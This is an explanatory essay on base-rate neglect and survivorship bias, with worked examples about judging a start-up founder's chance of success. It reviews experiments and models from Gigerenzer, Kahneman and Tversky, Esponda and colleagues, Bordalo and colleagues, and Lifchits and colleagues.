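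The version with counts also included two facts missing from the original: the test catches every case, and the people tested were a random sample. Cosmides and Tooby tried other versions to separate the effect of these facts from that of the counts, and found that the counts made most of the difference.

Part of the reason is simply that the arithmetic is easier. Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, describes driving to an HIV test that he needed for an American green card, and wondering what a positive result would mean. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, the test detected 99% of infections, and it was wrongly positive for 0.5% of uninfected men. He pictured 10,000 men. Two have the virus and will almost certainly test positive, and so will about 50 of the others. A man with a positive result therefore has about a 2 in 52 chance of being infected,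 or 4%. With counts, Bayes' rule becomes:

chance of infection = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the number of infected men who test positive and b is the number of uninfected men who do. The base rate isn't in the formula because it has already determined the sizes of a and b, so someone who never thinks about the base rate will still get the right answer.

Counts therefore seem to remove the need to weigh a base rate rather than teach people how to weigh one. Someone reading a magazine profile of a founder has no such counts.

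Gigerenzer and others have suggested that the mind evolved to handle counts, since our ancestors learned how common things were by seeing them one at a time. Barbey and Sloman prefer a more general explanation. They think people neglect base rates when they answer by quick association, and do better when they can see how smaller groups fit inside larger ones, as the 8 women fit inside the 10 and the 10 inside the 1,000. On this view, a diagram should help, as should anything else that makes the groups clear.

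Asking for a count is not enough by itself to make people use the base rate. Participants in Bar-Hillel's suicide problem had to give a count, but they received the base rate as a percentage, and many still ignored it.

### The dispute over whether the error disappears

Gigerenzer concluded in 1991 that experimenters could make base-rate neglect disappear by stating problems properly. He also denied that the neglect violated probability theory. Many statisticians define a probability as a long-run frequency. To them, the probability that one particular woman has cancer has no meaning, so no answer to a question about it can violate the theory.

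Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and overlooked evidence that people also misjudge frequencies. On the first point, their own causal cab problem had already shown people using a base rate. On the second, they had published an example in 1983. One group estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing", while another estimated about 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so there can't be fewer words of the second kind.

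In most of these results, base-rate neglect shrank but did not disappear. Students who drew the descriptions themselves still gave the base rate too little weight, and more than half of the people who saw the breast-cancer problem in counts got it wrong. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017), which combined 226 results from 35 articles, found even fewer correct answers, averaging about 4% with percentages and about 24% with counts. Not everyone who answered incorrectly was neglecting the base rate, since people can get these problems wrong in other ways.

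The argument from the definition of probability does little to help an investor, who has to decide about one venture whatever statisticians call its chances. Asking how many of the 545 invented ventures with the trait succeed also easily avoids the argument, because that question is about frequency. The answer is 50, and someone who says 500 is wrong under any definition of probability.

### Learning from results

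Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether people correct the error once they see how things turn out. Their task resembles judging ventures. A computer picked one of 100 projects at random, of which 15 were successes and 85 were failures. It then ran a test that was right 80% of the time. Participants stated the chance that the project was a success if the test was positive, and if it was negative. They then saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded. They did this for 200 rounds, with all past results listed on the screen and money at stake for accuracy.

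The numbers are the same as in the cab problem, so the correct answer after a positive test is 41%. In the first round, 56% of the 64 students who knew the base rate and the test's accuracy ignored the base rate completely, and fewer than 5% were right. Their average answer after a positive test was 64%. After 200 rounds, it had fallen only to 54%.

Another 64 students did the same task without being told the base rate or the accuracy. Their average answer fell from 60% at the start, when they could only guess, to 46% by the end. The extra information had left the first group worse off, because some of its members ignored the base rate in round one. The rest of that group did about as well as the students who had started with no numbers.

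The average of 54% hides a split among the students, much like the averages in the urn experiments. By round 200, about a third of the informed students were within ten points of complete neglect, and about a third were within ten points of the success rates they had seen.

Esponda and colleagues ran further versions to find out what was holding people back:

| Version | Average answer after a positive test, round 200 (correct: 41%) |
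|---|---|
| Knew the base rate and accuracy | 54% |
| Did not know them | 46% |
| Knew them, and learned after round one that their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Knew them, and saw a running table of success rates | 44% |
| Did not know them, and saw the table | 41% |

Telling people once that their first answer was wrong, without giving the right answer or explaining how to find it, removed most of the error. People who had completely ignored the base rate then learned about as well as anyone else, ending at 45%. They had been able to learn all along but had been too sure of their first answer.

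Confidence also made people pay less attention. In another version, participants could lock in their answers at any time and stop seeing results, which did not let them leave early. Of those who knew the base rate and accuracy, only half chose to see more than 20 rounds, and 4% saw all 200. Of those who knew neither, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200. People who had solved the problem had less need to watch, so stopping early wasn't always a sign of misplaced confidence.

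Esponda and colleagues used a simple model to separate the two effects:

later belief = (s × first belief + a × n × observed rate) ÷ (s + a × n)

Here n is the number of positive tests a person has seen, s is the strength of the first belief, measured in cases, and the attention term a is the fraction of the results that the person in effect takes in. The researchers estimated s from the versions with the running table, assuming that people there took in every result, and then estimated a from the original versions. For beliefs after a positive test, s was 4.2 for students who knew the base rate and accuracy and 2.2 for those who did not. The informed students had an a of 0.10, meaning they learned as if they had noticed one result in ten, compared with 0.18 for the others.

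In 200 rounds, a participant saw about 59 positive tests. With an observed success rate of 41%, the formula gives a final belief of about 51% for the informed group. If that group had been as attentive as the other, its figure would have been about 48%. The other group's figure is about 44%. Inattention and overconfidence therefore account for roughly equal parts of the difference between the groups.

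At the end, everyone saw a summary of their results and then tried a new problem, with a base rate of 95% and a test that was right 85% of the time. This time both groups knew the numbers. About 25% of the students who had known the numbers all along ignored the base rate, compared with 47% of the others, so some had learned a general lesson. But the lesson was incomplete, because after a negative test their average answer was 41%, when the correct answer was 77%.

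Whether people use base rates also depends on how they get their experience. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, describe a 1982 experiment by Christensen-Szalanski and Beach. People who had watched the outcomes and the evidence occur together used the base rate, while those who had watched only the outcomes and were told how reliable the evidence was did not. Similarly, an investor who knows that most ventures fail may make little use of that knowledge without having seen how often promising ventures fail.

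### When the stated base rate is the wrong one

All of these experiments take the correct answer to be the one calculated from the stated base rate with Bayes' rule. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had oversold the fallacy. He wrote that people almost always use base rates to some extent, which is compatible with the partial neglect in Benjamin's meta-analysis. He also argued that researchers should not call an answer wrong for differing from Bayes' rule unless they have checked that the rule's assumptions hold and asked what the person was trying to do. Finally, he criticized their methods because base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, and researchers had not considered how people use such base rates or ought to use them.

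One of those assumptions is that the case was drawn at random. Gigerenzer gives the example of a television programme in which a panel guesses a contestant's job. Producers choose contestants with unusual jobs, so a panellist who started from the most common occupations would do badly. Patients are not a random sample either, because most of them see a doctor after noticing symptoms. In the Harvard problem, 1 in 1,000 people have the disease. Suppose instead that 1 in 20 people who come to a clinic with certain symptoms have it. If the test catches every case, the chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease rises from 2% to 51%.

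This is a good reason to use a different base rate, but a poor reason to use none. The popular answer of 95% is correct only if half of the people tested have the disease. Gigerenzer points out that one could defend that assumption by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal chances to possibilities when nothing favours either. But the principle doesn't apply to a doctor who knows that the disease is rare.

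The same applies when conditions have changed. An investor may think it equally likely that the past decade's 1% success rate still holds and that the rate is now 4%, for an average of 2.5%. If the case evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the venture's chance of success is then about 20%. The old rate would give 9%, and ignoring base rates would give 91%.

People should leave out a base rate when the case evidence already includes it. Koehler notes that they can safely ignore base rates when the information in them is redundant. Suppose an experienced investor rates ventures as "promising", and 9% of the ventures with this rating have succeeded. The 9% already reflects how rare success is. Multiplying its odds by the prior odds of 1 to 99 would count that rarity twice and give a chance of about 0.1%.

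Connolly (1996), in *Are base rates a natural category of information?*, goes further. The fallacy depends on being able to label each fact as either a base rate or evidence about the individual, and he doubts that facts outside the laboratory come with such labels. Thomsen and Borgida (1996), in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, found much of Koehler's critique persuasive but thought he had overstated it. They defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. People still make errors in the cab and urn problems, where the labels are clear, so Koehler's objections do not explain those errors, though they matter more for ventures.

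### One start-up, several base rates

A software start-up whose founder has built a company before belongs to the classes of new ventures, software ventures and ventures with experienced founders, and each class may have a different success rate. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference-class problem. Gigerenzer faced the same problem when he went for an HIV test, because he belonged to several groups with different infection rates. In *Probabilistic fallacies*, Kyburg (1996) suggests that some participants in experiments may appear to neglect base rates because they have a different reference class in mind from the experimenter's.

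The table below adds invented detail to the earlier population of 10,000 ventures. The last column shows the chance of success given favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, such as the founder's fit with the magazine profile.

| Reference class | Ventures | Successes | Base rate | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new ventures | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 9% |
| Software | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 17% |
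| Experienced founder | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 29% |
| Software, experienced founder | 200 | 16 | 8% | 47% |
| The same, selling to hospitals | 10 | 2 | 20% | 71% |

Connolly's doubt about labels is harmless here, provided that each fact counts once. The founder's experience can be part of the reference class, which gives a base rate of 4%, or it can be treated as case evidence. Experienced founders run 40% of the successes and 9.7% of the failures, a likelihood ratio of about 4.1, and multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 99 also gives a probability of about 4%. It would be a mistake to start from the 4% and then count her experience again, which would raise the estimate to about 15%.

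A narrower class fits the start-up better but contains fewer cases. Only ten ventures match the start-up in every respect, and two of them succeeded. If the true success rate were 8%, ten ventures would still produce two or more successes about one time in five, so the 20% in the last row is weak evidence that hospital software ventures succeed more often. A sensible estimate lies between the two rates. If the investor treats the wider class as equivalent to 25 extra cases, two of them successes, the estimate is 4 successes in 35, or about 11%. The number 25 is a judgement, and should be larger if selling to hospitals seems unlikely to make much difference.

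Statisticians have more formal ways to make this trade-off. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, recommends model selection methods, which use a finer classification only if it improves predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistics alone cannot settle the probability for one individual, but can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once. Unlike a founder with one company, an investor who has estimated the chances of several hundred ventures can check whether about 10% of those given a 10% chance succeeded, then repeat the check for software ventures and for experienced founders.

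Records often lack a success rate for the combination of traits that matters. An investor might know that 2% of software ventures and 4% of experienced founders succeed, but have no figure for experienced founders in software, and the two known rates do not determine it. If the two advantages are independent among successes and among failures, the combined rate is about 8%, as in the table. If most of the experienced founders previously ran restaurants, their experience may add nothing in software, and the rate could be closer to 2%. The profile might also be weaker evidence within a narrow class. If nearly all experienced software founders fit it, fitting it hardly distinguishes the successful ones.

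A careful judge can still rule some answers out. None of the classes in the table supports the 91% that comes from ignoring the base rate, and only the class of ten ventures puts the start-up's chances above 50%. The investor may not need a more exact figure. If a success returns 20 times the stake and a failure returns nothing, the investment breaks even at a 5% chance of success, and every row is above that. If a success returns only three times the stake, it breaks even at 33%, so the investment looks bad in the first three rows and good in the last two. The investor would then need to find out how much the founder's experience is worth in software before investing.

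## Why resembling a past success is taken for a high chance of success

An investor who compares several reference classes may end up unsure whether a start-up's chances are 10% or 45%. Someone who ignores the base rate doesn't have this doubt and concludes that a founder will probably succeed because she resembles a famous one. Psychologists disagree about why people make this mistake, and their explanations differ on when it should happen and what should prevent it.

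### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Tversky explained this by representativeness, which means judging how likely a case is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. Kahneman and Shane Frederick later made this part of a more general idea, attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one that comes to mind at once, often without noticing the switch. To estimate how likely a founder is to build a hugely successful company, people need a success rate and some idea of how many failed founders share her traits. Instead, they judge how much she resembles the people who have built one, which requires only a mental picture.

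A founder resembles Mark Zuckerberg just as much whether one venture in ten succeeds or one in ten thousand. If people judge the chance of success by resemblance alone, their estimates should stay the same when the base rate changes, and they should overestimate that chance by the largest factor when success is rarest.

The Tom W. study is good evidence for this account, because the rankings by likelihood nearly matched those by similarity. Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2012), in *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments*, found a similar habit in a simulated stock market that rewarded accuracy. Participants saw each company's sales and costs, and learned from experience how these related to later price changes. They then judged the chance that a share would rise, or priced an asset that paid $10 if it did. Their valuations depended largely on the company's own figures. In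 earlier research with a similar task, Brenner and others found that people learned accurately how often prices rose, but only partly allowed for this frequency when they judged a particular company.

Partial neglect of the base rate is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because judging by resemblance alone would give the base rate no weight. Defenders can answer that people start from resemblance and then adjust too little for the base rate. A bigger difficulty is that some problems give people no resemblance to judge by. For example, a witness's report that a cab was Green doesn't describe a typical Green cab, and a positive blood test doesn't look like a disease.

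### Vivid cases and pallid statistics

Richard Nisbett and his colleagues argued in the 1970s that people neglect base rates because such figures are remote and dull. Someone choosing a car may have repair records for thousands of cars, but an uncle's angry account of one breakdown is easier to picture and so counts for more. If this is right, a colourful profile of a founder should lead people to neglect the base rate more than a plain list of the same facts would.

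A 1982 review by Taylor and Thompson, cited by Benjamin, found only weak evidence for this seemingly obvious idea. Newer experiments have found clearer effects, partly by measuring people's beliefs after a delay.

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, told people about three imaginary products and asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. Without further information, the right answer was 50%. For one product, participants saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, which gave one review's verdict and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences, such as a sushi dinner with stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third, they received no further information. The 985 participants answered immediately and again a day later, and could win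 $30 for accuracy.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50%, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift from 50%, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Recalled the type of information and whether it was favourable | 27% | 61% |

The statistic initially had slightly more effect than the story, contrary to what the vividness account predicts. Overnight, the statistic lost 73% of its effect, while the story lost about a third (32% in the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, 2024).

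Emotion explains little of the difference in memory. People remembered neutral stories 49% of the time, far more often than statistics. Graeber and colleagues think the main reason is that stories are distinctive, while sets of numbers are easy to confuse. The gap widened as they increased the number of products from one to three and then to six, which supports this explanation. People also remembered statistics longer when they imagined a typical review to go with them.

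Forgetting cannot explain why people neglected the base rate in the classic experiments, where they read it next to the description. Forgetting may matter a good deal when someone reads about failure rates one week and about a promising founder the next.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested whether stories have an effect that doesn't depend on forgetting. They asked 1,500 people to judge imaginary companies, each from one analyst's verdict, given either alone or with a story. Participants knew there was a 50% chance that the verdict was about a different company. When they learned that it was, they should have returned to their starting estimate. On average, they ended about 1 point away from it after a verdict alone and 4.2 points away after a verdict with a story. Neutral stories had no such extra effect.

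About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. Vividness therefore has some effect even without forgetting, but the four-point effect is small compared with the error in the cab problem, where the typical answer is 39 points too high.

### The fact that seems more relevant

Vividness also fails to explain Bar-Hillel's suicide problem, which gave people two dry statistics, one of which many ignored. Bar-Hillel concluded that people rank information by how relevant it seems and base their answer on the item that seems most relevant. A fact seems more relevant if it is more specific to the case, either because it describes a smaller group that includes the case or because it suggests a cause at work in the case. In the suicide problem, the percentage of married people describes everyone aged 25 to 35, while the threefold difference describes suicides,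 the subject of the question.

On this view, people would use a base rate when it seems as relevant as the other evidence. The accident version of the cab problem fits this prediction well. The view also implies that an investor would give more weight to a success rate for software founders who left university early than to the same rate for all new companies.

Urn problems are harder to explain this way. The colour of a drawn ball is as specific to the case as evidence can be, yet many people ignored it and answered with the base rate. The explanation may also be circular if the only sign that a fact seemed relevant is that people used it.

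In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo and colleagues reduced that risk by asking people what they had paid attention to. In their model, people notice whatever stands out and use only the number attached to it. It can stand out because the wording emphasises it or because it strongly favours one answer. Across 2,061 responses, people who said they had considered only which urn or cab company was more common were 42 percentage points more likely than others to answer with the base rate. Those who said they had considered only the evidence were 41 points more likely to answer with its accuracy. Some people may have worked backwards from their answers, but the explanations they wrote in their own words fitted the same pattern.

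Describing the witness as "very unreliable" and right "only about 80% of the time" led more people to answer with the base rate, although the original wording also gave the figure as 80%.

In an urn problem with a base rate of 15%, Bordalo and colleagues also raised the accuracy of the evidence from 70% to 90%. The share of people who gave the base rate as their answer fell from 33% to 23%, and the share who gave the accuracy rose from 16% to 23%. Grether's formula does not predict this. Its weights are fixed, so stronger evidence should change the answer without changing how much the base rate counts. If people judge founders as they judge urns, a more striking resemblance to a past success will make them less likely to think about the base rate at all.

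### Is representativeness too vague to test?

Kahneman and Tversky originally defined a representative event as one that resembles its parent population in essential properties and reflects the main features of the process that produced it. They did not say which properties were essential, and conceded that representativeness was "easier to assess than to characterize". Gigerenzer and other critics objected that an idea this loose could explain almost any result. Whether people judge a shy man to be a librarian or a farmer, one can find a resemblance to explain their judgment.

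The Tom W. experiment partly answers this objection, because its two sets of rankings could have differed. But it doesn't explain why Tom seemed similar to computer scientists, which formal models try to do. The simplest model uses the likelihood ratio as the measure of resemblance, so someone who mistakes resemblance for the odds of success would give the venture in the earlier example a 91% chance of succeeding.

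Another version, which Kahana, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Associative learning and representativeness*, trace to a 2016 paper by Bordalo and others, compares people who have a trait with people who lack it:

representativeness = chance of the outcome with the trait ÷ chance of the outcome without it

In the invented population of 10,000 ventures, 9.2% of those with the trait succeed, compared with 0.53% of the others. Ventures with the trait are therefore about 17 times as likely to succeed as the others, and 0.91 times as likely to fail (90.8% compared with 99.5%). This makes success far more representative of the trait than failure is, even though about ten times as many ventures with the trait fail as succeed.

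Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2019), in *Memory and Representativeness*, turned this comparison into a model of judgement. In a simple case of their model, it gives:

judged odds = (odds with the trait)ᵅ ÷ (odds without the trait)ᵞ

Here α is how strongly real frequencies affect memory, and γ is how strongly the comparison group interferes. Both sets of odds contain the prior odds as a factor, by Bayes' rule, so dividing one by the other leaves the prior odds raised to the power α − γ, which is the d of Grether's formula. If α is 1 and γ is 0.4, d is 0.6 and the venture's judged chance of success is 45%. That is higher than the 39% calculated earlier for the same d, because the person is also comparing the founder with people unlike her, who almost never succeed.

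Bordalo and colleagues tested the model by showing people 15 blue numbers and 10 orange ones, mixed with 25 other images, which were grey shapes for some people and blue words for others. The words don't affect how many numbers are orange, but under the model they should make the blue numbers harder to recall, because "blue" will also bring the words to mind. People who saw the blue words did give higher estimates for orange than people who saw the grey shapes. According to Kahana and colleagues, half of those who saw the words thought a number was more likely to be orange than blue, although only 40% of the numbers were orange.

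In another version, the blue numbers were small, while the orange numbers and the blue words were large. "Orange" and "large" now described the same ten numbers, but the model predicts a lower estimate for "large" because the large words interfere with it, and the results matched this prediction. A vague appeal to resemblance would not have predicted the difference. The models still cover only part of the original idea. Benjamin notes that representativeness has several components, and that each attempt to formalise it has concentrated on one.

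### What comes to mind

In *Memory and Probability* (2023), Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues describe someone who judges an outcome by trying to remember examples of it. Similar cases come to mind more easily:

chance of recalling a case = its similarity to the outcome ÷ the total similarity of all remembered cases

The person does this for success and for failure, discards any memories that don't fit, and compares how many examples of each are left.

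Suppose an investor remembers 100 ventures, one of which succeeded. Let the similarity between two ventures be 1 if they had the same outcome and 0.1 if they did not. When the investor thinks about success, the successful venture comes to mind 1 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9%, of the time. When the investor thinks about failure, a failed venture comes to mind almost 100% of the time. Comparing these two rates, the investor judges the chance of success to be 9 ÷ (9 + 100), or about 8%. The true rate is 1%, so the investor's estimate is about eight times too high even before learning anything about the founder.

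A description can make the error worse. When told that Steve is shy and withdrawn, people easily think of librarians and forget the much larger number of farmers, some of whom are also shy. But Bordalo and colleagues' model predicts that people will underreact to evidence that fits both outcomes fairly well. Hearing that a founder works hard, for example, also brings to mind many who failed. In experiments with 40 images, the researchers produced both overestimates and underestimates of rare events by changing how similar the images were, and people's estimates closely followed what they recalled.

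This account works best when people have to supply the base rate from memory. It explains less about experiments that give participants the base rate in writing, and it doesn't fit easily with the finding that Brenner's participants had learned the base rate accurately.

Kahana and colleagues object that ordinary recall favours whatever people have seen most often, so someone who has met many failed founders of a certain type should remember the failures. They propose that people instead rely on recognition, a quick sense of whether two things belong together. In their model, this sense depends much more on whether the two appeared in similar contexts than on how often they appeared together. They show that the model can reproduce the results of earlier experiments, including the one with coloured numbers.

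### Random error

People might also overestimate rare successes without any preference for stories or resemblance. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, assume that people count remembered cases in a sensible way but sometimes put one in the wrong category. If e is the chance of misclassifying a case, the average estimate is:

average estimate = (1 − 2e) × true probability + e

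With an error rate of 5%, an investor will on average estimate a true success rate of 1% as 5.9%. The estimate is too high because there are 99 failures that could be mistaken for successes for every success that could be mistaken for a failure. If the investor then applies Bayes' rule perfectly to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, they get a 39% chance of success. Someone with an accurate base rate and a d of 0.6 would give the same answer, so you can't tell from one judgement which mistake was responsible.

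Costello and Watts point to several findings that fit the model. People overestimated the chances of rare events in a video game they had played and underestimated those of common ones. In other studies, people did the same with causes of death. People's estimates also obeyed some laws of probability on average, as the model predicts when the errors in different estimates cancel.

Noise is a poor explanation of the cab problem, though. The problem states the base rate, so people don't have to estimate it from memory, and random errors would pull answers from 41% towards 50%, not up to 80%. They also wouldn't explain why people give different answers for cabs and urns.

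### Quick base rates and several causes at once

Many psychologists have explained base-rate neglect by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. People form an impression from the description through fast, intuitive thinking, and may then correct it for the base rate through slow, deliberate thinking. If this explanation is right, people should ignore base rates in their first answers and use them more when they have time to think.

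In an experiment with 62 people, base rates affected even the first answers that came to mind. In one problem, Paul was randomly chosen from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. He was well spoken and career-minded, and lived in a beautiful home in a posh suburb. Some participants saw only such descriptions, while others also saw the numbers. Everyone gave a first answer on instinct, then a second after as much thought as they liked. People who saw the numbers took no longer to give their first answer.

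When a description conflicted with the numbers, participants who reconsidered moved about 30% of their answers towards the base rate and 23% away from it, although the average answer moved slightly towards the description. Answers to these problems clustered near the two extremes, and three-quarters of the participants gave at least one answer at each end. So the same person could follow the base rate in one problem and the description in another. Still, a stated base rate of 995 in 1,000 is hard to overlook, and people might not think as quickly of one that nobody has mentioned.

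Several causes may act together. In four experiments published in 2023, 23 people estimated the chance of cancer, drunk driving or an enemy sniper from a base rate, a test result and figures for the test's accuracy. In the first three experiments, they overestimated the chance by an average of 33 points. Together, the factors explained about 30% to 45% of the variation in answers, and no single factor accounted for more than 53% of the explained variation. In the cancer problem, the test result accounted for 48% of the explained variation and the base rate for only 2%.

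These experiments were small, and three of them used only two base rates, 5% and 0.5%, which limited how much effect the base rate could have. They also compared each factor's influence with an equal share, although Bayes' rule does not require the factors to have equal influence. The results don't show which of the psychological accounts is correct, because someone who relied on the test result might have found it more vivid, more relevant or more noticeable.

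### The founder in the profile

Suppose a reader knows that 1% of ventures succeed, then reads a magazine profile of a founder and puts the founder's chances of success at 60% instead of the correct 9%.

If readers judge a founder's chance of success by how much she resembles past successes, learning that the success rate is 0.1% rather than 1% will hardly change their estimate, though the correct estimate for her falls to 1%. If the vividness of her profile is the cause, readers should give a lower estimate when they see only a one-line note that she fits the usual type. An equally colourful account of a similar founder who failed might also lower their estimate.

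On the relevance account, readers dismiss the 1% because they see it as a fact about companies in general. They should take it more seriously if it is the success rate of founders who left university early, or if it comes with the reasons those founders failed. On the attention account, printing the success rate above the profile should help, but less so when the founder looks even more like a famous one.

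The ratio model also predicts that readers will lower their estimate of her chance of success if they learn that more of the founders unlike her have succeeded, even if the success rate among founders like her is unchanged. In the model, success seems characteristic of founders like her partly because it is rare among other founders.

Under the noise model, the reader would overestimate her chances even without a profile if they had to judge the success rate from memory. Seeing the 1% rate in print should remove most of the error.

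Memory could matter most after the reader puts the magazine down. Suppose the reader starts with the correct answer of 9%. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment, statistics lost 73% of their effect by the next day and stories lost 32%. If the base rate and the profile fade by the same amounts, and the remaining shares are used as the weights in Grether's formula (d = 0.27 for the base rate and c = 0.68 for the profile), the reader's estimate the next day is 58%. This is a rough illustration, because the experiment measured fading in percentage points and used product reviews, but it shows how a sound judgement could become a poor one without any new information.

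## Learning from successes when the failures are not shown

The reader in the last example knew that 1% of ventures succeed. Most people who read about founders don't have such a figure, so they judge the success rate from the ventures they know about. Magazines seldom write about failures, so successes are heavily over-represented among those ventures. Statisticians call this flaw survivorship bias, because the sample consists mostly of survivors. Selection neglect is the mistake of treating such a sample as if it were the whole population.

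### A wrong rate and an underused rate

Base-rate neglect and selection neglect can both make people judge success more likely. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how rare success is, which can happen even when someone knows the exact rate. Someone who neglects selection may instead have the wrong base rate but weigh it correctly.

Suppose an investor hears about all 100 successes in the invented population of 10,000 ventures, but only one failure in ten, whatever the founder was like. She knows of 100 successes and 990 failures, so she thinks about 9% of ventures succeed. If she hears about all the successes and a share f of the failures, then:

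odds she sees = true odds ÷ f

The table shows what each error does to her estimate for a founder who fits the magazine profile (a likelihood ratio of 10).

| | Base rate she believes | Judged chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1% | 9% |
| Base-rate neglect (d = 0.6) | 1% | 39% |
| Selection neglect (nine failures in ten hidden) | 9% | 50% |
| Both | 9% | 72% |

For this founder, a d of 0.6 inflates the investor's estimate as much as hiding 84% of the failures. The final estimate alone doesn't show which mistake the investor made, but an observer could find out by asking the investor how many ventures in 100 succeed. Telling the investor that the rate is 1% would completely correct selection neglect, but it would not correct a d of 0.6, because an investor making that mistake already knows the rate.

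Missing cases can also make people too pessimistic. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) mentions a study of how people judge the value of schooling. Successful children from poor neighbourhoods tend to move away, so the families who stay see too few of them and may underrate education.

### Five graduates or five dropouts

Writers of popular business books often leave out the failures, and then leave out the successes that don't fit their theme. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary trait that is more common among failures than among successes. Only 6 of the 17 successes have the trait, but a writer can still pick five successes, four of which have it. The paper's real example is the claim in Malcolm Gladwell's *David and Goliath* that an extraordinary number of successful entrepreneurs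 are dyslexic, for which the evidence came from one survey with a 7% response rate.

To test whether such examples change what people believe, Lifchits and colleagues recruited 1,650 people online and asked them to bet on a founder. They explained that a "unicorn" is a start-up valued at more than $1 billion. Some participants then saw five unicorns with founders who had graduated from college, others saw five with founders who had dropped out, and a third group saw no examples. Both lists used the same companies, each of which had at least one founder of each kind. Spotify, for instance, appeared with either Martin Lorentzon, a graduate, or Daniel Ek, a dropout.

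Participants also read that many unicorns had founders of the opposite kind, and answered questions checking that they understood how one-sided the list was. They then chose between an unnamed graduate and an unnamed dropout, knowing that both would come from a representative database of start-ups. They would win $1 if the founder they chose had built a unicorn. The main analysis covers the 1,317 people who answered all the checks correctly.

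| | Saw five graduates | Saw no examples | Saw five dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 451 | 460 | 406 |
| Bet on the graduate | 87% | 47% | 32% |
| At least "fairly confident" | 85% | 74% | 78% |
| Gave a causal explanation for the bet | 49% | 66% | 32% |

Five names therefore made a difference of 55 percentage points, among people who had just acknowledged that the names were hand-picked. Among participants who gave a causal explanation, 85% of those shown graduates explained why graduates do better, compared with 38% of those shown dropouts. At most about 3% of any group said they had chosen what the experimenters seemed to want.

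The examples should have made no difference. By Bayes' rule, one should bet on the dropout if dropouts are more common among successful founders than among founders in general. Suppose 20% of all founders dropped out, and a fair sample of successful founders shows that 40% of them did. Then:

dropouts' chance ÷ graduates' chance = (40% ÷ 20%) ÷ (60% ÷ 80%) = 2.7

A sample of successes alone can be informative if it is representative and the person knows how common the trait is among all founders. Five successful founders chosen because they dropped out cannot show whether 40% or 4% of successful founders did.

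The bet compared two kinds of founder and did not measure how likely people thought success was. Someone would bet on the dropout whether they believed the chances of building a unicorn were 0.11% for dropouts and 0.10% for graduates, or 60% and 20%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selected examples change which traits people associate with success, but it doesn't show whether they make success seem more common. Participants' confidence ratings don't show this either, because they measured confidence in the choice between the two founders.

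Two features of the design also make the 55 points hard to interpret. As Lifchits and colleagues acknowledge, a choice between two options can exaggerate a change in belief, because a slight change can reverse an undecided person's bet. The study also paid out as if either founder had a 1 in 500 chance of success, so the average bet was worth a fifth of a cent. Participants did not know this, but anyone who realised how rare unicorns are had little reason to think hard. On the other hand, the lists had none of the storytelling of a business book, and participants had to pass a test on how the cases were selected, which readers of those books don't.

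### How other people's decisions hide the failures

Failures can be missing from the record even when nobody leaves them out to tell a good story. Ventures that investors turn down never start, so they leave no results to learn from. In Jehiel's model, these missing results can make later investors too optimistic, even if they have seen every venture that went ahead.

In his example, half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. A lucrative business gives an investor a good or a medium impression, with equal probability, and a poor one gives a bad or a medium impression. Different investors notice different things, so a business that looks good to one may look medium to another. Suppose a lucrative business brings in 100, a poor one brings in nothing, and opening either costs 60. (The numbers are added here for illustration.)

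In this example, a business costs 60 to open and returns either 100 or nothing. A medium impression means that the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average return is 50 and the business is not worth opening. Investors who know this open a business only when their impression is good, and only lucrative businesses give a good impression, so every open business is lucrative. A newcomer who doesn't know the odds has a medium impression of her own project. She looks at the open businesses that also strike her as medium and finds that all of them returned 100, so she opens hers, with an expected loss of 10.

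If everyone reasons as she does, the mistake partly corrects itself, because some poor businesses now open too. Among the open businesses that look medium to her, the share of lucrative ones falls from 100% to two-thirds. She would still value a medium-looking business at 67, which is more than the cost. If the cost were 70, some investors would hold back, and the market would settle when three-quarters of the medium-looking businesses opened. The visible average would then be 70, although the true average would still be 50.

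The newcomer's error therefore requires both missing failures and investors who have different impressions of the same business. If everyone had the same impression, any open business that looked medium to her would have looked medium to its owner too. The medium-looking businesses she could see would then be a fair sample of all medium-looking businesses, and her method would give the right answer.

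The better other investors are at avoiding poor businesses, the fewer failures she sees and the easier success looks to her.

### Three dice

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, turned this model into a game. A project consists of three ten-sided dice and succeeds if they total at least 22. An investor sees one die and decides whether to invest. In the high-stakes rounds, an investment costs €1 and a success pays €3.40, so investing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of success is above 29%.

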